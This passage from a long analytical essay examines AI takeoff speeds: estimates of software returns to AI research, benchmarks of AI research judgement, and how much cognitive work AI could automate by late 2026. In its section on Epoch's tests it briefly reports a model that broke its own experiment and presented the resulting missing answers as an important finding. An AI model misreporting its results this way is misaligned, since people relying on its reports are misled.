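If r stayed at 2, software would become infinitely efficient after about three and a half years, but this can't happen because r must fall to zero as software approaches its physical limits. The acceleration is also less abrupt than the word "explosion" suggests, since no value of r makes a doubling take less than half as long as the one before. Progress can still be very fast for a while when r is below 1. If the quickest doubling took one week and each later one took twice as long as the last, software would improve another 16-fold over the following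 30 weeks.

Davidson estimated in 2023 that there was about a 65% chance of such acceleration once AI had fully automated AI research. The *Takeoff speeds report* bases this estimate on image recognition, where the computing power needed to run a system of fixed accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, while the number of computer vision researchers grew by about 19% a year. These figures imply an r of about 2.9. Davidson cut this to 2.2 because effort on that particular problem had probably grown faster than the field. He then cut it to 1.7 because researchers had cared little about efficiency before 2012, which left some easy gains available, and finally to 1.1 because returns will probably be lower by the time AGI arrives. After these adjustments, he gave roughly even odds that efficiency gains alone would be enough.

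AI researchers would also make AI more capable, and Davidson thinks this matters more than making it more efficient to run. In experiments with the board game Hex, for example, a system that received ten times as much training needed a fifteenth of the computing power to play equally well. Including such improvements raised his estimate of r to about 3 and the probability to 85%. He lowered the probability to 70% to account for the need for experiments, and then to 65% because some past improvements in algorithms may have come from adapting them to ever larger computers, which would not be possible on fixed hardware.

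If the acceleration happens, he expects it to continue until the same chips do 100 to 1,000 times as much useful work. Each step in his 65% estimate is reasonable, but most are judgements about how far to adjust a number taken from one narrow field, so the argument supports "more likely than not" better than a specific percentage.

The penalty for duplicated work does not lower the estimate further, because the historical figures already include it. They measure the progress researchers made despite duplicating each other's work.

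### Estimates since 2023

Later work has mostly put r close to the dividing line of 1. Among the estimates Tadepalli lists, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found 0.83 for computer chess, and Ho and Whitfill (2025) found 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Davidson and Houlden (2025) used 1.2, and Eth and Davidson (2025) gave only a range, from 1 to 4. Most of the ranges around the central estimates include values below 1.

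Tadepalli also argues that a single number leaves out an important distinction between two kinds of progress. In the usual model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks.

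In his model, progress on fixed hardware accelerates only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit overall progress, as Amdahl's law suggests. If only capability improves, the same chips must cover more tasks, and the number of automated researchers doesn't grow. Each condition has its own version of r, which must be above 1.

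Tadepalli combines four estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen, and finds that efficiency has improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year, so each doubling of research has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which is a return of 1.07.

The capability estimate uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where a task's length is the time it takes a person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work people still have to do. The resulting return is 3.45, well above the threshold.

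Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from a period when people did most of the research. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter limit, since it had the lower return in 80% of the draws. In the baseline case, lowering the return on efficiency by about 6% would be enough to prevent the acceleration.

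The four estimates of efficiency growth differ greatly. One is 1.17 a year (as a continuous rate), and another, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, is 0.09. Learning the true figure would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, more than learning everything else in the model.

The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it could overstate the chance of acceleration. It could also understate that chance, because it treats AI that chooses experiments better than any human as merely more efficient, and because AI never takes over the last human tasks in the model. The capability estimate, a return of 3.45, is probably less secure than it looks, because it assumes that the long programming and research tasks in METR's tests represent everything that AI researchers do.

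### Measuring AI as a researcher

Applying Davidson's formula to a real company requires knowing what share of its research AI has automated. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) attempts to list the tasks involved. It divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories and over sixty tasks, such as watching a training run and catching problems as they appear. Epoch's staff rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement. A 3 means AI does large chunks of the work under close direction, and a 4 means it does most of the task but a person supervises and approves the result.

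The difference between a 4 and a 5 matters a great deal because the formula counts a task as automated only when AI replaces the people doing it. If AI scored 4 on every task, researchers would be far more productive, but the automated share would be zero unless someone counted supervision as a separate task. Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective and notes that AI might not need to do some of the tasks, such as writing memos to colleagues. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has sorted its research into 378 kinds of task and weighted them by staff time, but has published only the overall shares.

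*TasteVal* tests how well AI chooses and interprets experiments, which are some of the hardest parts of AI research. It uses eight open-ended problems typical of leading work in the field. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each problem, and the test compared 20 AI models with the best human attempt. An AI that reached the same score with half the computing power for experiments counted as twice as good. By that standard, the leading models' skill has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

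This result matters because computing power for experiments is scarce, and an AI that learns twice as much from each experiment is like having twice as many chips to run them on. Another year at the same pace would bring a 16-fold improvement, although the uncertainty in the trend allows anything from about five-fold to more than a hundred-fold. But the test gives the AI a problem and feedback after every experiment, whereas a researcher also has to decide which problems are worth working on.

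AI does not yet seem to be good at that kind of judgement. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six leading models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose small follow-up experiments, predict the results and rank the proposals. A separate program then tried to run all 415 experiments, and three AI models judged the outcomes. They considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those were also non-obvious and went beyond the original paper. The models' first choices matched the judges' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke could not show that they did better than choosing the experiment the model had written down first.

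*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead used human judgement as the standard. It gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and measured how often they preferred the same one as experienced researchers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. Neither this result nor Kanke's is conclusive, because safety research may be unusually hard to judge and Kanke's judges were AI models. Together with *TasteVal*, the two results suggest that AI is quickly getting better at working through a research problem with feedback but still adds little to choosing which problem to work on.

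Choosing problems takes a small part of researchers' time, but under Amdahl's law it could limit how much AI speeds up research. If it accounted for 10% of the work and AI could do everything else, research could go at most ten times as fast. With Davidson's value of ρ, the limit would be a thousand times as fast.

METR's estimate for Anthropic gives a rough idea of the overall effect so far. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI made research about 1.8 times as fast. If we ignore duplicated effort, Davidson's formula implies that AI had automated between 18% and 44% of the company's research tasks. The figure is 18% if the company ran enormous numbers of AI copies, and 44% if AI only just kept up with its human researchers.

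### What happens if research is automated first

AI's help shortens the time from 20% to 100% automation more if AI has already taken over much of AI research by the time it can do 20% of other work. The table repeats the earlier calculation for different initial shares of AI research done by AI. It assumes that people alone would need 12 years to get from 20% to 100% and that AI's share of research rises steadily to 100% from its initial level. The last column applies the Full Takeoff Model's penalty for duplicated work.

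| AI's share of research tasks at the start of the interval | Interval with the smallest gain | Interval with duplicated work |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 years | 6.0 years |
| 40% | 3.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 80% | 1.2 years | 2.3 years |

The speed in all these cases comes from AI taking over more of the research, and none of them requires progress to accelerate on fixed hardware. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson similarly concludes that a very fast takeoff would probably start with a quick transition to AGI. If software took a year to double just before AI automated research and a week just after, that jump in speed would matter more than any later acceleration.

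The value of r affects the length of the interval if AI automates all of AI research while it still can't do many other jobs. Suppose two orders of magnitude of the gap remain at that point, the supply of chips is fixed, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month. Better software would then close the gap in about three months if r is 2, nearly seven months if r is 1, and more than eight years if r is 0.5. Growth in the supply of chips would shorten the eight-year estimate considerably. Tadepalli's range for the return on efficiency, from 0.45 to 2.52, includes all three values of r.

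## Whether anyone can tell how much work AI could automate today

Timing the interval requires knowing when AI reaches 20%. In late 2026, one method implies that AI could automate less than 2% of cognitive tasks, while others, read literally, imply more than 20%. AI has probably not passed 20%, because most of its work on whole projects is still worse than a client or employer would accept, but no existing measurement rules out that it has. Each method omits at least one part of Davidson's definition: what employers could get AI ready to do within a year, the weighting of tasks by pay, or whether there are enough chips to replace everyone.

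### What customers pay for AI

Davidson based his 2023 figure of less than 1% on revenue. Estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, while automating 1% of tasks would be worth about $500 billion a year. He acknowledged that AI might add more to output than its sellers earned, and that he didn't know how reliable the market estimates were.

Scott Alexander objected on Astral Codex Ten that AI companies may capture only a fraction of the value they produce, especially since they often give their products away. Davidson agreed, but thought the market was so far below the 1% mark that the conclusion still held. If the $10 billion market estimate is right, the conclusion fails only if AI companies capture less than a fiftieth of the value they produce, but if the $100 billion estimate is right, it fails if they capture less than a fifth, which is quite possible.

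The same calculation for 2026 still gives a low figure. In November, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, treated the first trillion dollars of AI revenue as still to come. A trillion dollars a year would correspond to 2% of tasks if AI companies captured all the value, so Davidson's method gives a figure below 2%. If the companies capture a tenth of the value, a trillion dollars would correspond to 20%.

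AI companies could capture an even smaller share. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that leading models did a set of professional tasks about 100 times more cheaply than experts. People earn about $10 trillion a year for a fifth of the world's cognitive work. If AI did that work and AI companies charged 1% of what people earn for it, they would bring in only $100 billion. The real saving is smaller, because OpenAI counted only the price of running the models, not the cost of supervising them and fitting them into a workplace. But even if AI is only ten times cheaper than people, its revenue could be a tenth of the value of the work it does.

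Revenue can also change when ability doesn't. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an index of general ability, and cost 2.5 times as much per unit of text. Although the newer model used less text on the index's tasks, customers who switched would still have paid more for similar results on that kind of work.

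Revenue reflects the supply of chips, since customers pay for AI that is actually running. Its main fault is that it omits work that AI could readily automate but hasn't yet. An insurer that could hand its claims to AI within a year but hasn't started adds nothing to revenue, although Davidson's measure would count that work. Revenue also weights tasks by the price of the AI instead of the pay of the people who did them.

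Davidson's model can't serve as a check on the revenue estimate. With its default settings, AI doesn't reach 1% of tasks until about 2029, but Davidson chose its inputs partly so that the AI of 2022 would fall below 1%.

### Comparing AI's work with a professional's

A more direct method is to give AI real work and ask professionals to judge the results, as OpenAI did with a test called GDPval. OpenAI started with the nine industries that each contribute more than 5% of US output. From each, it chose up to five knowledge-work occupations with the highest total earnings. An occupation counted as knowledge work if at least 60% of its tasks involved no physical work. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, software developers, estate agents and film editors.

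Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had produced in their jobs, such as a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. The tasks come with reference files and take an expert about seven hours on average. Other professionals from the same occupation then compare the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and judge whether one is better or the two are equally good.

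In the first results, from September 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Its work was at least as good as the expert's in just under half of the 220 tasks OpenAI used for the comparison. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* put this share at 84.9% for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

OpenAI has since stopped featuring this figure in its major announcements. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) instead gives Elo ratings, which rank models against one another as in chess, on a version of the test called GDPval-AA. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 254 points more than GPT-5.5, which by the usual Elo formula means that judges would prefer its work about 81% of the time. This large improvement doesn't show how often either model matches a person. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports no GDPval results. It includes another test of long professional tasks, Agents'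 Last Exam, on which the new model scored 59.3%, up from 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Read literally, GDPval implies that AI passed the 20% mark in spring 2026. The 44 occupations it covers earn about $3 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of all US wages. If AI could readily do 85% of their work, it could do about 21% of all US work, weighted by pay, even without counting other occupations.

This reading has several problems. The score is a share of comparisons on selected tasks, not of everything these people do. The test gives AI a clear request and all the files it needs, whereas a lawyer may first have to find out what a client wants and whether a brief would help. AI also gets only one attempt and can't revise its work after feedback. Even if only 15% of the work is worse than an expert's, an employer who can't tell which 15% has to pay someone to check all of it.

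GDPval therefore omits much of what "readily" requires. It only partly accounts for pay, because OpenAI used wages to choose the occupations but gave each the same number of tasks, so concierges count as much as software developers. It also leaves out the cognitive work in manual jobs, which Davidson's measure includes. If that work makes up half of the world's cognitive work by pay, and AI can do almost none of it, AI would have to do about 40% of the rest to reach 20% overall.

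### Why matching experts has not meant automation

Two months before GPT-5.5's result, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) pointed out that AI had already matched experts on GDPval, with little visible effect on the economy. The article attributes this mismatch to a general problem with benchmarks. Developers want tests they can run quickly and often, so they choose tidy tasks with clear end points, and success on these doesn't carry over well to untidy work.

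Anson Ho, the Epoch researcher who wrote the article, tested this on his own job. He spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each of three tasks and then forecast when it would succeed.

| Task | What happened | Ho's forecast of a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for Epoch's economic model GATE | The site worked but gave wrong results and lacked some features | Late 2027 |
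| Analyse survey data and write an article about it | The article had so many small faults, even after about 40 comments, that Ho would rather have started again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article onto two websites | One AI struggled to copy and paste, and another invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

Ho, like most employees, would have found copying the article much easier than building the website. GDPval doesn't test tasks like moving text between web pages, but an employer can't hand over the whole job until AI can do them reliably. This particular weakness may not last. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half as long.

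Three tasks from one researcher's job are a very small sample, but Epoch has since repeated the exercise on a larger scale, giving six models 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

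The failures were often errors of judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow but still put far too much into a chart, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one. A colleague who didn't know the subject well might have accepted GPT-6 Astra's mistake, so counting such errors understates the harm they do.

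Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing such tasks makes sense in a test of what AI still can't do, but it makes the results a poor guide to the share of work AI can do. If Epoch removes each task once AI masters it, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unable to do the job. The same caution applies to the November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee.

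Epoch's tests come closer than GDPval to measuring what an employer could use, but they may set too strict a standard for "readily". Ho allowed an hour at most, whereas a firm that spent a year writing instructions, reorganising its files and building automatic checks might get acceptable work from the same models.

### Whole projects for paying clients

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from real freelance projects, including architecture, product design, animation, data analysis and game development. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, or an average of about 25 hours and $580 per project. AI has to complete each project in full, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result as at least as good as the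 professional's.

When the index came out in late 2025, the best AI succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

Some of the increase probably came from a better setup, so it is an unreliable measure of how much the models themselves improved. The newer models had a full desktop computer with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. But an employer preparing seriously for AI would also build a good setup, so the higher figure is more relevant to Davidson's definition.

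GPT-5.5 matched or beat experts 84.9% of the time on GDPval but completed only 6.3% of the freelance projects. The projects' greater length explains little of the difference. An average project takes a professional about as long as three and a half GDPval tasks. If GPT-5.5 had an independent 85% chance of success at each task-sized part, it would complete about 56% of projects. The Center for AI Safety also found that models did no worse on projects that took people longer.

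The kind of work probably matters more. Many of the projects require AI to operate design software and judge the result by eye. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator and a crude 3D model that didn't match it. An automatic judge often missed such problems. It estimated that GPT-5.5 had succeeded on 17.9% of projects, nearly three times the human judges' figure, though it still ranked the models in almost the right order. An employer who used AI to check AI's work could overestimate its success in the same way.

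The index can understate AI's abilities as Davidson defines them, because his definition counts the smallest tasks separately. An AI that does nine tenths of an animation well but ruins the soundtrack fails the project, although it could have saved the animator most of a week. The projects are also a poor sample of the world's paid work. They include a lot of design and video but leave out nursing, management and most office administration, so the index almost entirely omits the pay weights.

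| Test | What counts as success | Result | How it weights the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Work at least as good as an expert's | 84.9% of comparisons (GPT-5.5) | Equally between 44 high-earning occupations |
| Remote Labor Index | A whole project that a client would accept | 15.8% of projects (Fable 5) | Equally between freelance projects |
| Epoch's tests of its own work | Work that Epoch would accept from an employee without changes | No tasks, though the best models met 65% of requirements | By the work of one research organisation |

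Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index rise. But they warn that even a high score would not mean that AI could automate a whole profession, because the tasks in both benchmarks are too self-contained. A rising score is therefore better evidence that AI is approaching 20% automation than that it has reached it.

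Kan and colleagues argue that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few fields where very capable AI is worth the most. Their benchmark therefore covers 11 of these fields, including chip design, law and drug-related biology, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%. Selecting fields this way is reasonable for tracking the best models' progress but wrong for Davidson's measure, which starts at a fifth of all the world's cognitive work, including work in the fields the benchmark leaves out.

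### Tasks AI could help with and tasks people use it for

Testing AI on every kind of work would be very expensive, so economists often rate tasks instead. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues called a task "exposed" if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. By this standard, about 15% of US workers' tasks were exposed to a language model alone, and between 47% and 56% were exposed when extra software was built around the model.

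The estimated share of work AI could automate depends heavily on that software. As a rough conversion, if every task takes equally long and pays equally well, halving the time for 15% of tasks saves 7.5% of all work, while halving it for 47% to 56% saves 24% to 28%. The higher range is already above the 20% starting point for takeoff, although Davidson used revenue in the same year to estimate that AI was below 1%.

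Most of the software did not exist in 2023, and the raters judged what AI might do without testing it. An exposure rating therefore does not reflect whether an employer could make the change profitably within a year. It also counts saving half of a worker's time as a success, even if the worker is still essential.

Records of how people use AI don't rely on guesses about what it could do. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by the occupational task they resemble. Its first release, in February 2025, found that people were using Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36% of occupations, and for at least three quarters in about 4%. By January 2026, the first figure had risen to 49%, based on combined data from several releases.

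These figures measure whether people use AI for a task, not how much of the work AI has automated. A task counts once enough conversations match it, even if most people in the occupation still do it without AI. If a few hundred accountants use Claude to draft letters to clients, letter-writing counts as a task for which accountants use AI. In more than half of the conversations in the first release, people worked with Claude, for instance by asking for feedback on a draft, instead of handing it the whole task.

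Records of use can also understate what AI could do, because they cover only one company's customers and leave out tasks that AI could do but nobody has tried to give it. Like revenue, they reflect what people have already done, so they omit the "readily" clause. They aren't weighted by pay either, although researchers could add wages for each task. The estimate that generative AI was involved in at most 3.5% of US working hours in August 2024 also counts only actual use, but it is far lower.

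### Enough copies to replace everyone

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and the exposure ratings don't account for whether there are enough chips to run the AI. The number of AI copies needed depends on how fast AI works, and the available figures for this differ enormously.

About 3.5 billion people work worldwide. Treating all their work as cognitive and equally paid, a fifth of it amounts to 700 million full-time jobs. OpenAI found that models did GDPval tasks about 100 times as fast as experts. An AI can also run for all 168 hours of a week instead of 40, which makes another factor of 4.2. Each copy would then replace about 420 people:

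700 million ÷ 420 ≈ 1.7 million copies

The Remote Labor Index allows up to 24 hours for projects that take professionals about 25 hours on average. An AI that needed all of that time would work no faster than a person and would gain only from its longer week:

700 million ÷ 4.2 ≈ 170 million copies

Developers could probably run 1.7 million copies at once, since one server can handle many requests, but running 170 million copies of a leading model would be much harder. AI might therefore be able to *perform* 20% of cognitive tasks some time before it could *automate* them. Davidson expects this delay to be short because a world able to train AGI would have spare computing power. That reason applies less well if 20%-AI arrives early and needs many hours of computing for each task.

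Cost is less of an obstacle. The Center for AI Safety capped spending per project at $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, while a professional costs $580 on average. Even the higher cap is only about a quarter of the professional's cost, but failed attempts also cost money. If Fable 5 spent $150 on every project and succeeded on 15.8% of them, each success would cost about $950.

### Asking forecasters

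Surveys could in principle avoid these difficulties by asking experts to weigh all the evidence. But researchers' answers depend heavily on whether they are asked about tasks or jobs.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016 and published the results the following year. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which would exist "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The median forecast gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. They also asked separate questions about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median forecast gave that a 50% chance of arriving within 122 years.

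The two definitions describe almost the same thing. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, since jobs consist of tasks. The second definition does not require employers to have adopted the machines, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider only whether automation was feasible. The difference of 77 years therefore comes mostly from how people think about the two questions.

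In the 2023 repeat, with 2,778 researchers, both forecast dates were much earlier, but 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations were still 69 years apart.

Ho's forecasts for his own work are similar. He expects AI to manage all three of his test tasks by about early 2029, but expects to keep his job for some years after that by moving on to whatever AI still can't do. If AI learns to prepare good questions for Epoch's podcast, for example, the difficult part becomes asking good follow-up questions during the recording. People may overlook these less obvious parts of a job when they think about "every task" but remember them when they think about the job itself.

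A more recent survey avoided some of this ambiguity by asking about a definite standard. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

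That milestone is stricter than Davidson's 100%-AI in one way, because 100%-AI only has to match an ordinary professional. It is easier in others, since it excludes manual jobs and doesn't require enough chips to replace everyone. The median is also earlier because it excludes the possibility that AI never reaches the milestone this century. The panel's dates are much later than those of the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters think AI could match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Different definitions may explain some of that gap, but the two groups clearly have different expectations.

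None of these surveys asked when AI would be able to do 20% of cognitive tasks. An estimate of the interval that takes its start from a question about tasks and its end from a question about jobs would be unreliable, because the change in wording alone could add decades.

### No tracker for the 20% mark

No public tracker or forecasting question seems to use Davidson's definition. Existing trackers follow benchmark scores, revenue, usage or the length of tasks AI can complete, and forecasting questions are usually about AGI or one named test.

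To track how much work AI could automate, researchers could draw a random sample of the world's cognitive tasks, with each task's chance of selection proportional to its total pay in 2020. Employers in each field would then try to automate the sampled tasks, with up to a year to adapt their work. A task would count as automatable only if automating it was profitable and there were enough chips to do so everywhere. Ho has suggested a step towards this, with economists, lawyers, mathematicians and others regularly giving AI three real tasks from their own jobs and publishing the results.

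Even a good tracker would date the start of the interval late and imprecisely. If employers needed the full year to show that a task was ready, the result would describe AI as it was a year earlier. With 1,000 sampled tasks and a true share of 20%, the measured share would usually fall between about 17.5% and 22.5% because of chance alone. In a three-year takeoff, AI could be far above 20% by the time people agreed that it had reached that level.
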